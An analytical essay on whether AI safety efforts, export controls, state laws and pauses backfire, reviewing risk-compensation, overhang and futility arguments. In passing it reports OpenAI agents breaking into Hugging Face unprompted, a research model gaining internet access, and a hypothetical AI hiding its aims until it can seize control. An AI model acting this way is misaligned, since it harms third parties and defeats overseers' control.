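DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it seems that export controls backfired. It trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the first version of the US export rules. The United States banned them a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. A shortage gives engineers a reason to be efficient, but a company with plenty of chips can copy their methods and train something larger. Chinese developers may also have learned from American models' answers, as OpenAI alleged after R1 appeared.

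By late 2026 China was still slightly behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap is probably larger.

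We can't tell from these figures whether the controls backfired, because we can't observe how far behind China would have been without them. A gap of three months is a modest success if China would otherwise have drawn level, but if it would have been a year behind, the controls spurred it on. The evidence about chips seems to me to favour the controls' defenders only slightly.

Even if the controls clearly failed, that would not automatically count against AI safety, because they had other aims. The officials who announced them said they wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, military supercomputers and surveillance. The announcement came nearly two months before ChatGPT appeared, when extinction was hardly a political subject. The controls do have some connection to AI safety, since Jason Matheny, who once researched existential risk at Oxford, held senior technology posts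 in the White House until a few months earlier. But people worried about AI disagree about the policy. Landau-Taylor notes that some want strong export controls, while others would prefer conciliation with China and an international treaty.

### State laws and OpenAI's pauses

Three American states have passed the kind of laws safety advocates wanted. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

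| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar requirements, and from 2028 pay for an independent audit every year |

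The advocates' role in state AI laws is easier to trace than their role in the investment boom, because bills have named sponsors. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. After the governor vetoed it, Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written it, wrote SB 53, drawing on the advice of an expert panel the governor had appointed. Months before SB 53 passed, Landau-Taylor complained that groups funded by Open Philanthropy were playing a growing part in writing state AI laws. Without these groups, legislators would probably still have regulated deepfakes and chatbots for children, but they would have had less reason to ask companies for plans to prevent catastrophes.

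Advocacy very likely caused these laws, but their direct benefit to safety could be small. Several leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. New York's law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's revenue.

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, but advocacy's role is uncertain. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Together the pauses lasted less than four weeks at one company, whereas the 2023 letter had asked every laboratory to pause for six months.

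The immediate causes of OpenAI's pause were failures inside the company. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and any company would worry about lawsuits and losing customers after that, whatever its staff thought about extinction. Defenders of safety work cannot credit two decades of warnings with a pause that followed a break-in if critics cannot blame the pause letter for investment that ChatGPT was already attracting. Safety researchers may have affected how OpenAI used the pause. It now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers developed these for industries such as nuclear power, and AI safety researchers had spent years urging AI companies to adopt them. OpenAI's internal messages from September would show who asked for the pause and why, much as the 2015 emails show what its founders feared.

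## Arguments that safer or slower AI must end up more dangerous

Disputes about why OpenAI was founded, or what effect a warning had, depend on how people would otherwise have acted. Some writers argue instead from general premises about how AI develops and how people respond to risk. They claim that safety measures or a pause would leave the world in more danger, almost regardless of what happened in the past.

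### The doomed rock climber

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that work on AI safety may make AI more dangerous, just as chalk can endanger a climber who is certain to fall. The climber is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will only help her get higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would therefore be wrong to give it to her.

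They accept that AI could destroy humanity, so they share the field's main concern. The version of the argument they rely on has four premises:

1. Certain Failure: we are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
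4. Common Decency: we should not do something if we expect things to go worse as a result.

If all four premises are true, we should not adopt AI safety measures. The argument does not apply to every precaution, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous in future.

An optimist about alignment rejects Certain Failure, and a small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that without safety measures AI fails early and does 4 units of damage, and that with them it fails later and does 10. If failure is certain either way, the measures make things worse. But if they have some chance of preventing failure altogether, they are worth having whenever:

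chance of preventing failure > 1 − (damage from early failure ÷ damage from late failure)

Here the chance has to be above 60 per cent. If the late failure would be a thousand times as bad as the early one, the chance has to be above 99.9 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues therefore think ordinary optimism is not enough, because reducing the number of disasters only postpones the next one, and by then AI will be more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows.

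They doubt that safety measures can reliably prevent disaster. These measures depend on fallible regulators, programmers and off switches, a problem they call bottlenecking. They also describe a perfection barrier, meaning that very high safety takes precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random. AI may help to make AI safe, but they expect the balance between protection and danger to fluctuate, and even a brief period when danger is ahead could be enough for disaster.

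These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they do not make failure certain. The paper counts as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. That makes Certain Failure easier to believe but weakens its link to Armageddon, since an AI system could cause such an accident without escaping human control. Two of the paper's three authors have since treated survival as a real possibility. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might be saved. It calculates that someone who gives each an even chance of working, if the others before it have failed, should put the chance of destruction at about 6 per cent.

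The other replies accept that AI will fail. Those who favour mitigation reject Getting Worse because they think we can limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it, and that mitigation may delay a failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might leave the climber better off, because although they would help her get higher, she could also grab them as she fell. Much alignment research could work the same way, if a system that mostly does what people intend also does less damage when it goes wrong.

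Holists, as the paper calls them, look beyond the first failure. Some think that people would learn more from a serious failure, or that the benefits of AI will outweigh the eventual disaster. Others point to cases like this one: a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly but still saves 2,000 lives. The paper classifies holism as an attack on the Comparison premise, but this example counts against Getting Worse, because the first disaster is bigger and the world is still better off.

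They reply that the later attacks may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. The argument then depends on whether a small disaster changes what people do. A climber who falls starts again from the ground, but AI developers keep what they have learned and can continue from the height they had reached. Without the chalk, humanity might therefore suffer the low fall and then the high one.

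The Comparison premise has a similar weakness, because it assumes that developers without safety measures would not get as far before something went wrong. One reader of the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues observed that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to align AI. Another objected that the argument overlooks the main safety measure that campaigners such as Yudkowsky propose, which is to stop. A halt keeps the climber near the ground, so the argument, if sound, supports slower AI. The paper itself mentions bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

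### When better safety technology encourages risk

Developers may respond to a safety advance by building something more powerful than they would otherwise have dared to. Economists call this risk compensation, and Peltzman suspected it in drivers with seat belts. Robert Trager and four colleagues developed a mathematical model of it for companies competing to build AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but some years later the systems in use are as dangerous as before.

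In the model, companies trade safety against performance. After the discovery, a company can keep the same performance with less risk, or accept the old risk and get more performance. Each company wants to beat its rivals, so it has a reason to choose performance, and competition can cancel the whole safety gain. Total risk can even increase, but Modeling Cooperation explains in a note that this happens only if the discovery works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins the race. It considers this highly unlikely in practice.

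Competition is not essential to the mechanism, so a single developer and some invented numbers are enough to show when risk rises. Suppose that:

chance of avoiding disaster = e^(−power ÷ safety)

Power measures the system the developer chooses to build, and safety measures the quality of the available safety technology. The risk of disaster depends only on the ratio of power to safety, so an advance in safety raises the risk if the developer responds by increasing power by a larger factor. Suppose the developer's current position is worth 1 to it, a successful system is worth 1 + power, and a disaster leaves it with nothing. The developer will choose the power that maximizes (1 + power) × (chance of avoiding disaster). The most powerful system anyone knows how to build has a power of 3.

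| Safety technology | Power the developer chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (it builds nothing) | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

When safety doubles from 2 to 4, the developer triples the system's power, and the risk rises from 39 to 53 per cent. If the developer kept the same system, the risk would fall to 22 per cent. After that, the developer can't increase the power any further, so every later safety improvement reduces the risk. The percentages are artificial, but the pattern of risk rising and then falling is familiar. Passengers began dying in jet crashes only after jets became safe enough for airlines to sell tickets, and later improvements made each flight much safer.

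Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. Such companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, so they cannot respond to a safety advance by taking more risk. More careful companies have been building less powerful systems than they could, and a small advance may tempt them to build more powerful ones.

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find the same pattern among rival states. Each state in their model decides whether to deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the risks better. Safety advances can increase the shared risk until the technology is already fairly safe, after which they reduce it. This turning point comes earlier between bitter enemies, because a smaller safety advance is enough to tempt them to deploy the riskier versions. A state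 that is slightly behind may also cut corners, while one that is hopelessly behind gives up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the point about corner-cutting. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove the unsafe choices.

Lower risk may also prolong a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that could cause a shared disaster. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A safety advance could therefore remove their main reason to slow down.

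These arguments make an offset likely, but a perverse effect requires more. A company might release any model whose estimated risk is below a fixed limit. Each time safety improves, it can release a more powerful model, and the risk returns to the limit. The offset ratio is then about 1, and safety research has made AI more useful without making it safer or more dangerous. For the ratio to go above 1, the company would have to relax the limit, overestimate how much the research had achieved, or be one that would have built nothing without the research.

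### Overhang and the case against a pause

If safety advances can tempt developers to go faster, slowing them down directly might be better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which making inputs more expensive improves safety if developers respond by cutting performance more than safety. The usual objection to slowing developers down is that it builds up overhang, which they could later use all at once.

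Paul Christiano made this argument about investment, RLHF and training costs, in passages that Richard Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*. He wrote that low investment in AI agents built on language models creates "dry tinder", because once the incentives grow, developers will invest heavily and quickly make all the easy improvements. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, so that progress would be slower at first and more abrupt later. And he preferred that training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If companies could spend at most $100 billion, they could scale up a $10 billion system tenfold, but a $1 billion system a hundredfold.

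Christiano thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF, which means an offset ratio below 1. He did not say that slowing down would backfire. Sam Altman went further in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, citing overhang as a reason to want AGI soon.

Seven months later, Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, applied the idea to the proposal for a pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she argued that researchers would learn less about alignment if they could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended and give great power to whoever controlled the first new systems. She also argued that a pause would drive research underground or into countries with weaker rules.

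Overhang alone is not enough to make a pause backfire. Suppose capabilities normally rise by one unit a month, a pause holds them still for six months, and they then rise by two units a month until they catch up, which takes another six months. AI is never more capable during that year than it would have been without the pause, so no dangerous system arrives early. The drawback is that developers pass through twelve units of progress in six months instead of twelve months, so they have half as long to study each new level.

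The pause therefore gives safety researchers more time with weaker models and less with stronger ones. This is harmful if they learn much more from the stronger models, as Belrose and Christiano both believe, but helpful if they still have plenty to learn from the weaker ones or if governments need the time to write rules. The separate risk that research moves abroad depends on which countries take part.

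Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on AI risk, raised another objection in a 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that people will probably accept only a limited amount of delay, and that an early pause may use up willingness that would be more valuable when AI is close to being dangerous. This is plausible, especially if the early pause is expensive and does not seem to have averted anything bad. But willingness may not be fixed, since a first pause could also give governments the inspectors and legal powers needed for a second. OpenAI announced its two pauses of 2026 about a month apart, so the first did not prevent the second. This example involves only one company reacting to its own failures, though, and voters might be less patient.

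### Ngo's replies, and the evidence of 2026

In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that people can use the overhang argument to excuse speeding up anything. They choose the input they want to work on and assume that some other input will hold progress back later. People have used this argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and better public understanding of AI. Others have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, or considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always an input that nobody in AI safety has decided to speed up yet.

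An argument of this form can be right about one input but not about all of them at once, because if every input has already grown, nothing remains to slow progress later. The usual reply is that chip supply will still limit progress because chips are hard to make, but Ngo doubts that this limit will hold. He cites a report that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. He also mentions that Situational Awareness, an investor he associates with AI safety, put $400 million into disrupting a bottleneck in chip production.

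Ngo adds that progress usually builds on earlier progress. Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development, and if so, the effects of an early push would compound. Ngo also thinks the argument about computing power cannot be falsified, because its supporters can always imagine a world in which things went worse.

Evidence from late 2026 fits poorly with the expectation that early progress would bring slower progress later. Companies had spent several years buying and using as many chips as they could get, and progress sped up. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks, in skilled human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about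 seven months in its first estimate, from March 2025. In another post that month, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR looked at how well OpenAI's base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. METR calculated that their errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

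A believer in overhang can answer that the acceleration would have been even sharper if companies had held back. Nobody can check this, which was Ngo's complaint.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. If better methods caused most of the progress, using up spare chips early was a poor way to slow the later stages. It also gave researchers more computing power to find those methods.

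The same evidence supports part of Belrose's case. The earlier *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If governments banned large training runs for a year but research on algorithms continued at that rate, companies could get about six times as much out of the same chips on the day the ban ended. To avoid a large overhang, a pause therefore has to cover research as well as training. That may be more feasible than it sounds. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it would slow the search for better algorithms too.

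### Accidents as warnings

Safety measures could also do harm by working too well. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a "Crucial Scenario" in which an AI system in 2030 is capable of destroying a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Since the city survives, nobody intervenes, and companies go on to build more powerful systems. In 2040 they release one that can get round the old technology, and it destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further research in time.

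*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, an April Fools' Day post, extends this reasoning to argue that campaigners for a pause should let companies race towards a disaster that turns the public against AI, while people who want rapid progress should support safety rules that prevent such a disaster. It compares work on minor harms to improving a car's suspension so that it drives more smoothly off a cliff. At the end, the author disowns the argument and warns that clever schemes in complex systems tend to have irreversible consequences.

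Suppose the city has 100,000 people and the world has 8 billion. Letting the city be destroyed would save lives in expectation if it raised humanity's chance of survival by more than 1 in 80,000. That low threshold makes the scheme tempting, but it is dangerous because only the 100,000 deaths are certain, and nobody can estimate a disaster's effect on world politics that precisely. A frightened government might ban AI research or take it over for military use, and a tiny change in the estimate would turn a reason to allow the disaster into a reason to prevent it.

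Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that an accident must be large enough to frighten people if it is to lead to a ban, but larger accidents are less likely. AI must also clearly have caused it, and it must not look like a fault that engineers can fix with a small change. They cite the destruction of the *Hindenburg* in 1937, which they say ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Both examples are weaker than they seem, because aeroplanes were already overtaking airships and American utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors before 1979. The authors also mention counterexamples. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, but neither cars nor the devices that pollute have been banned.

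Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object on ethical grounds to any strategy that makes serious accidents more likely. The accidents would do real harm, while the ban they are meant to prompt might never come and might prove unnecessary. They also think the strategy could fail in the cases that matter most. An AI system that could eventually take control may behave well until it is strong enough to succeed, so there might be no earlier accident to learn from.

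They propose using anger about lost jobs instead. Rapid automation could unite workers in many countries behind a ban, and they suggest that supporters of a ban might have to oppose measures that reduce the harm to workers, because workers "need to feel the pain". They admit that this is ethically dubious and could bring authoritarian governments to power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no case in which unrest among workers led to a permanent ban on automating a whole field. The English Luddites, who opposed textile machinery, failed. Widespread automation would also make a ban harder, because economies would depend more on AI.

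In the same reply, they say that they do not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They recommend accident leveraging, which means putting more effort into turning an accident into effective policy once it has happened. This is much easier to defend, and a safety researcher could do it while working to prevent accidents. But in their original paper they went somewhat further, suggesting that people who take the idea seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards rather than requiring licences in advance, partly because licences are more likely to prevent the accidents.

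The events of 2026 have given the argument little support so far. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI was plainly the cause, and the incident attracted a great deal of attention. OpenAI paused briefly, but no government banned research on more capable AI. A deadlier accident might have had a larger effect. But California had passed its law on catastrophic risks the year before, without a disaster to prompt it, and the people who campaigned for it wanted to prevent accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that anyone who hopes to use an accident to win stricter rules needs a record of trying to prevent accidents, because the public is unlikely to trust people who did nothing to stop it.

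## Futility, jeopardy and the reformers' own stock arguments

Some critics of AI safety say that it makes AI more dangerous. Others make the futility argument, that attempts to restrain AI will change nothing that matters, or the jeopardy argument, that these attempts will damage something valuable people already have.

### The claim that nobody can restrain AI

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, has published an unusually plain futility argument. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley and says that putting barriers in its way will "only delay the inevitable". Its reason is that companies that use AI to replace workers will outcompete those that use it only to assist them. For example, a vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand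 rooms with nobody there.

Part of their evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. These cases suggest that most inventors are replaceable, but they are poor evidence about whether governments can stop a technology, because nobody was trying to stop aluminium or the telephone.

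Failed attempts at control are more relevant. Catholic monarchies could not control the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from being copied abroad, and American restrictions on encryption software collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues also discuss two apparent successes. They say the United States could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas were close substitutes, and that human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. So they are claiming only that nobody can stop a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. That may be right, but their main example, nuclear weapons, gives it only mixed support, since just nine countries have them and South Africa built some and then gave them up.

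They concede that delay may be possible, and delay is what many safety advocates want. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and they cite OpenAI's training of GPT-4 two years later as a sign of how quickly invention follows once it becomes possible. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. A two-year delay therefore matters a great deal for whether AI will be safe, even though it hardly matters for whether AI will arrive.

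The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If a few engineers can bring automation closer, other people can presumably hold it back. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, gives that name to the belief that automation is inevitable, and replies that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

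Futility claims about politics are easier to check. A Bloomberg columnist wrote in The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024) that the AI safety movement had died that May and that complete safety in advance had never been realistic. Since then, three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks, and the heads of leading companies have supported a slowdown. The movement had not died, but the laws are mild, so the columnist may still be right that nobody will seriously restrict AI.

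### "Someone else will build it"

AI companies usually claim more narrowly that their own restraint would be futile. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build it, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

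The claim that one company's stopping would barely delay AI is plausible when rivals are close together, although Karen Hao disputes it for OpenAI's early years. Suppose five companies are within a month of one another. If one stops, AI arrives at most a month later. Each of the five can truthfully say this about itself, but if they all stopped, the delay would depend on how far behind the sixth company was.

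For countries, much depends on China. Sebastian Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap suggests that China could soon catch up if American companies stopped alone, though it might take longer without new American models to learn from. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union did sign such treaties, so the comparison is not hopeless. China first responded to the American companies' proposal by calling it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

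Amodei made that proposal eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable. He said he wanted to slow down because AI had started to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both are reasons to think a slowdown more desirable, but neither is evidence that China would be easier to persuade. They may still have made a slowdown more feasible, because the companies' own unwillingness was part of the obstacle, so executives who call a race unstoppable are partly describing their own decisions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. Days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had reported that OpenAI wanted a slowdown too.

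So far Anthropic has offered very little. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later models' capabilities. Amodei called this a small first step and an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. The 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days.

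In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one company test whether others would stop by halting its frontier training, moving the staff to alignment and products, and resuming if nobody follows. If rivals carried on, the company would have lost some time but learned that the futility claim was correct, at least for the moment. Irving was answering a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, which he thinks oversimplifies the game theory. He argues that a conditional pause is not always easier to sell to a company than a plain one, because the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do.

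Restraint also comes in degrees. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to restrain AI when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. On this view, the useful question is how much restraint is possible and what would increase it.

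### What safety rules might endanger

President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). This is a jeopardy argument because it says that new rules would endanger something already achieved, the American lead. A rule endangers that lead if it delays American companies by more months than they are ahead. In its stock form, people make this argument against any rule, but a requirement to publish a safety plan might take a few employees a few weeks and delay no model.

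The worry is more serious for a real slowdown. Häggström finds 84 days absurdly short as a safety measure, but it is nearly all of the three-month lead in Raschka's comparison. The lead would shrink by less than that, since researchers could keep using older models during each waiting period. Still, the two numbers show why Amodei wrote of a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of autocracies. In January he proposed lengthening the lead by keeping advanced chips from China, then using some of it for safety.

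Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, draws a different conclusion from the same problem in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". People who agree that the lead is short can therefore disagree about whether to race or seek a treaty.

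Other critics fear for civil liberties and open models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a government would have to restrict open models, control access to closed ones, and create a licensing system that gave it lasting power over what people may publish in order to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They ask supporters of such measures where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries.

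Their historical examples support both sides. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, but courts and later administrations removed the restrictions on such software. In both cases, officials sought sweeping powers but ended up with less. Dynamite is a better example for Kapoor and Narayanan, since the terrorism that followed its invention helped to expand FBI surveillance. Whether AI rules threaten open models depends on what the rules contain. The three state laws passed so far mainly require plans, incident reports and audits.

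In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch argue that a style of reasoning common in longtermism draws attention and money away from existing harms. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If someone multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, no harm that affects only the present can outweigh the result. Müller and Spielkamp also say that companies can appear responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for what their products do now.

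They are right that the calculation, applied without limits, would override every other concern. It is less clear that the calculation has displaced work on present harms. They point to Open Philanthropy's grants for safety research, and to a fellow it placed in 2022 with a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. To show displacement, they would also need to know where the money and the senator's time would otherwise have gone. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics rather than on algorithmic discrimination. Attention is more limited than money, since a legislature can hold only so many hearings. But the European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of danger, so a legislature can sometimes deal with them together.

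### Whether safety work can be both useless and harmful

The futility and perversity theses are hard to hold at the same time, as Hirschman noticed. If AI safety work changed nothing, it cannot have caused a race. Anyone who believes that AI would have arrived on the same day whatever people did cannot also claim that safety work accelerated it.

Critics can avoid the contradiction by saying that the work was useless for one purpose but had an effect in some other way. Remmelt Ellen believes that safety research is futile because nobody can ever control AGI, and that talk of safety brought staff and money to companies trying to build it. Both claims could be true. In terms of the offset ratio, Ellen puts the direct benefit at about zero and the indirect harm well above that, which makes the net effect harmful rather than zero.

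| Critic | What the work or policy fails to do | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen | Make AGI controllable | Attracts people and money to the companies building it |
| Landau-Taylor | Halt AI research | Moves the research towards the military |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for more than a few months | Leaves society unprepared if governments rely on it |

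Kapoor and Narayanan hold all three of Hirschman's theses in one essay, mostly consistently. They say adversaries can match the most advanced models within months, which makes controls largely futile. They fear that controls will harm open research, which is the jeopardy argument. They also make the perversity argument, writing that if governments rely mainly on controls, the damage will be "that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". They would rather spend on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

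The step to perversity needs an extra premise, that controls reduce spending on resilience. A government could impose controls and also fund resilience, and controls that hold for six months would give hospitals six months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think early testing of new models could give defenders more time. The perverse effect would come from complacency, and a critic could test for it by checking whether spending on defences falls after new controls come in. In their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. That claim is also conditional, and someone who expects superintelligence soon could accept it and still want the measures.

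AI companies use a similar combination in their own defence. They say that others would have built AI nearly as fast, so they had little effect on its speed, but that their care makes a large difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. A company can have little effect on speed and still make a large difference through its care, but to argue this it has to support both the claim that its rivals would have been nearly as fast and the claim that they would have been less careful.

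### The reformers' own stock arguments

Reformers have their own versions of the three theses. In his 1993 essay in The American Prospect, Hirschman matched each with one of the arguments he had found among their opponents:

| Opponents of a reform say | Its supporters say |
|---|---|
| It will make matters worse (perversity) | Disaster is coming unless we act at once |
| It will change nothing (futility) | History is on our side |
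| It will endanger earlier achievements (jeopardy) | It will strengthen them, because all good things go together |

Hirschman thought reformers could most easily do without the argument from imminent disaster. After 1917, Western reformers often warned that there would be a revolution without reform. After the Second World War, advocates of foreign aid said poor countries would otherwise fall to the Soviet Union. Hirschman called this a kind of blackmail, because people who believe disaster is about to strike stop asking what else a measure might do.

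Safety advocates often argue from urgency. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) writes that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. Grace also thinks that a society that stopped AI development would very probably start again later.

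To put rough numbers on Grace's comparison, suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year and that a rule delays it by one year. The delay would allow 10 million deaths, which is a large number on its own. But if advanced AI might also kill all 8 billion people alive, the rule saves lives in expectation as long as it lowers that chance by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Grace may well be right about the comparison, but it depends on the rule actually lowering the risk. A rule that backfired would allow the 10 million deaths and also raise the risk.

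The evidence supports some parts of the urgency claim better than others. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months, which is good evidence that capabilities are growing fast. If that rate continued, AI could complete tasks about three times as long after 6 months and ten times as long after 12. This doesn't show that a swarm could take over the internet, which also depends on how well people defend their computers and whether the agents would try. The attack on Hugging Face shows that some agents will attack targets nobody told them to attack. Researchers could test the rest of Amodei's forecast on a closed copy of a network. Since he gave a date, people can check the forecast by September 2027, though if no takeover happens, that might also mean that precautions had worked.

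In 2024 the Bloomberg columnist argued against urgency by noting that stock markets were at new highs, which one would not expect if the world were about to end. This evidence is weak, because an investor who correctly bet on the end of the world could not collect the money.

People who want America to race argue from urgency, as reformers do. They say that China will win unless America hurries. The same kind of reasoning, with Google as the rival, helped to start OpenAI in 2015. If founding OpenAI did backfire, it may be partly because urgency left little time to ask whether it would.

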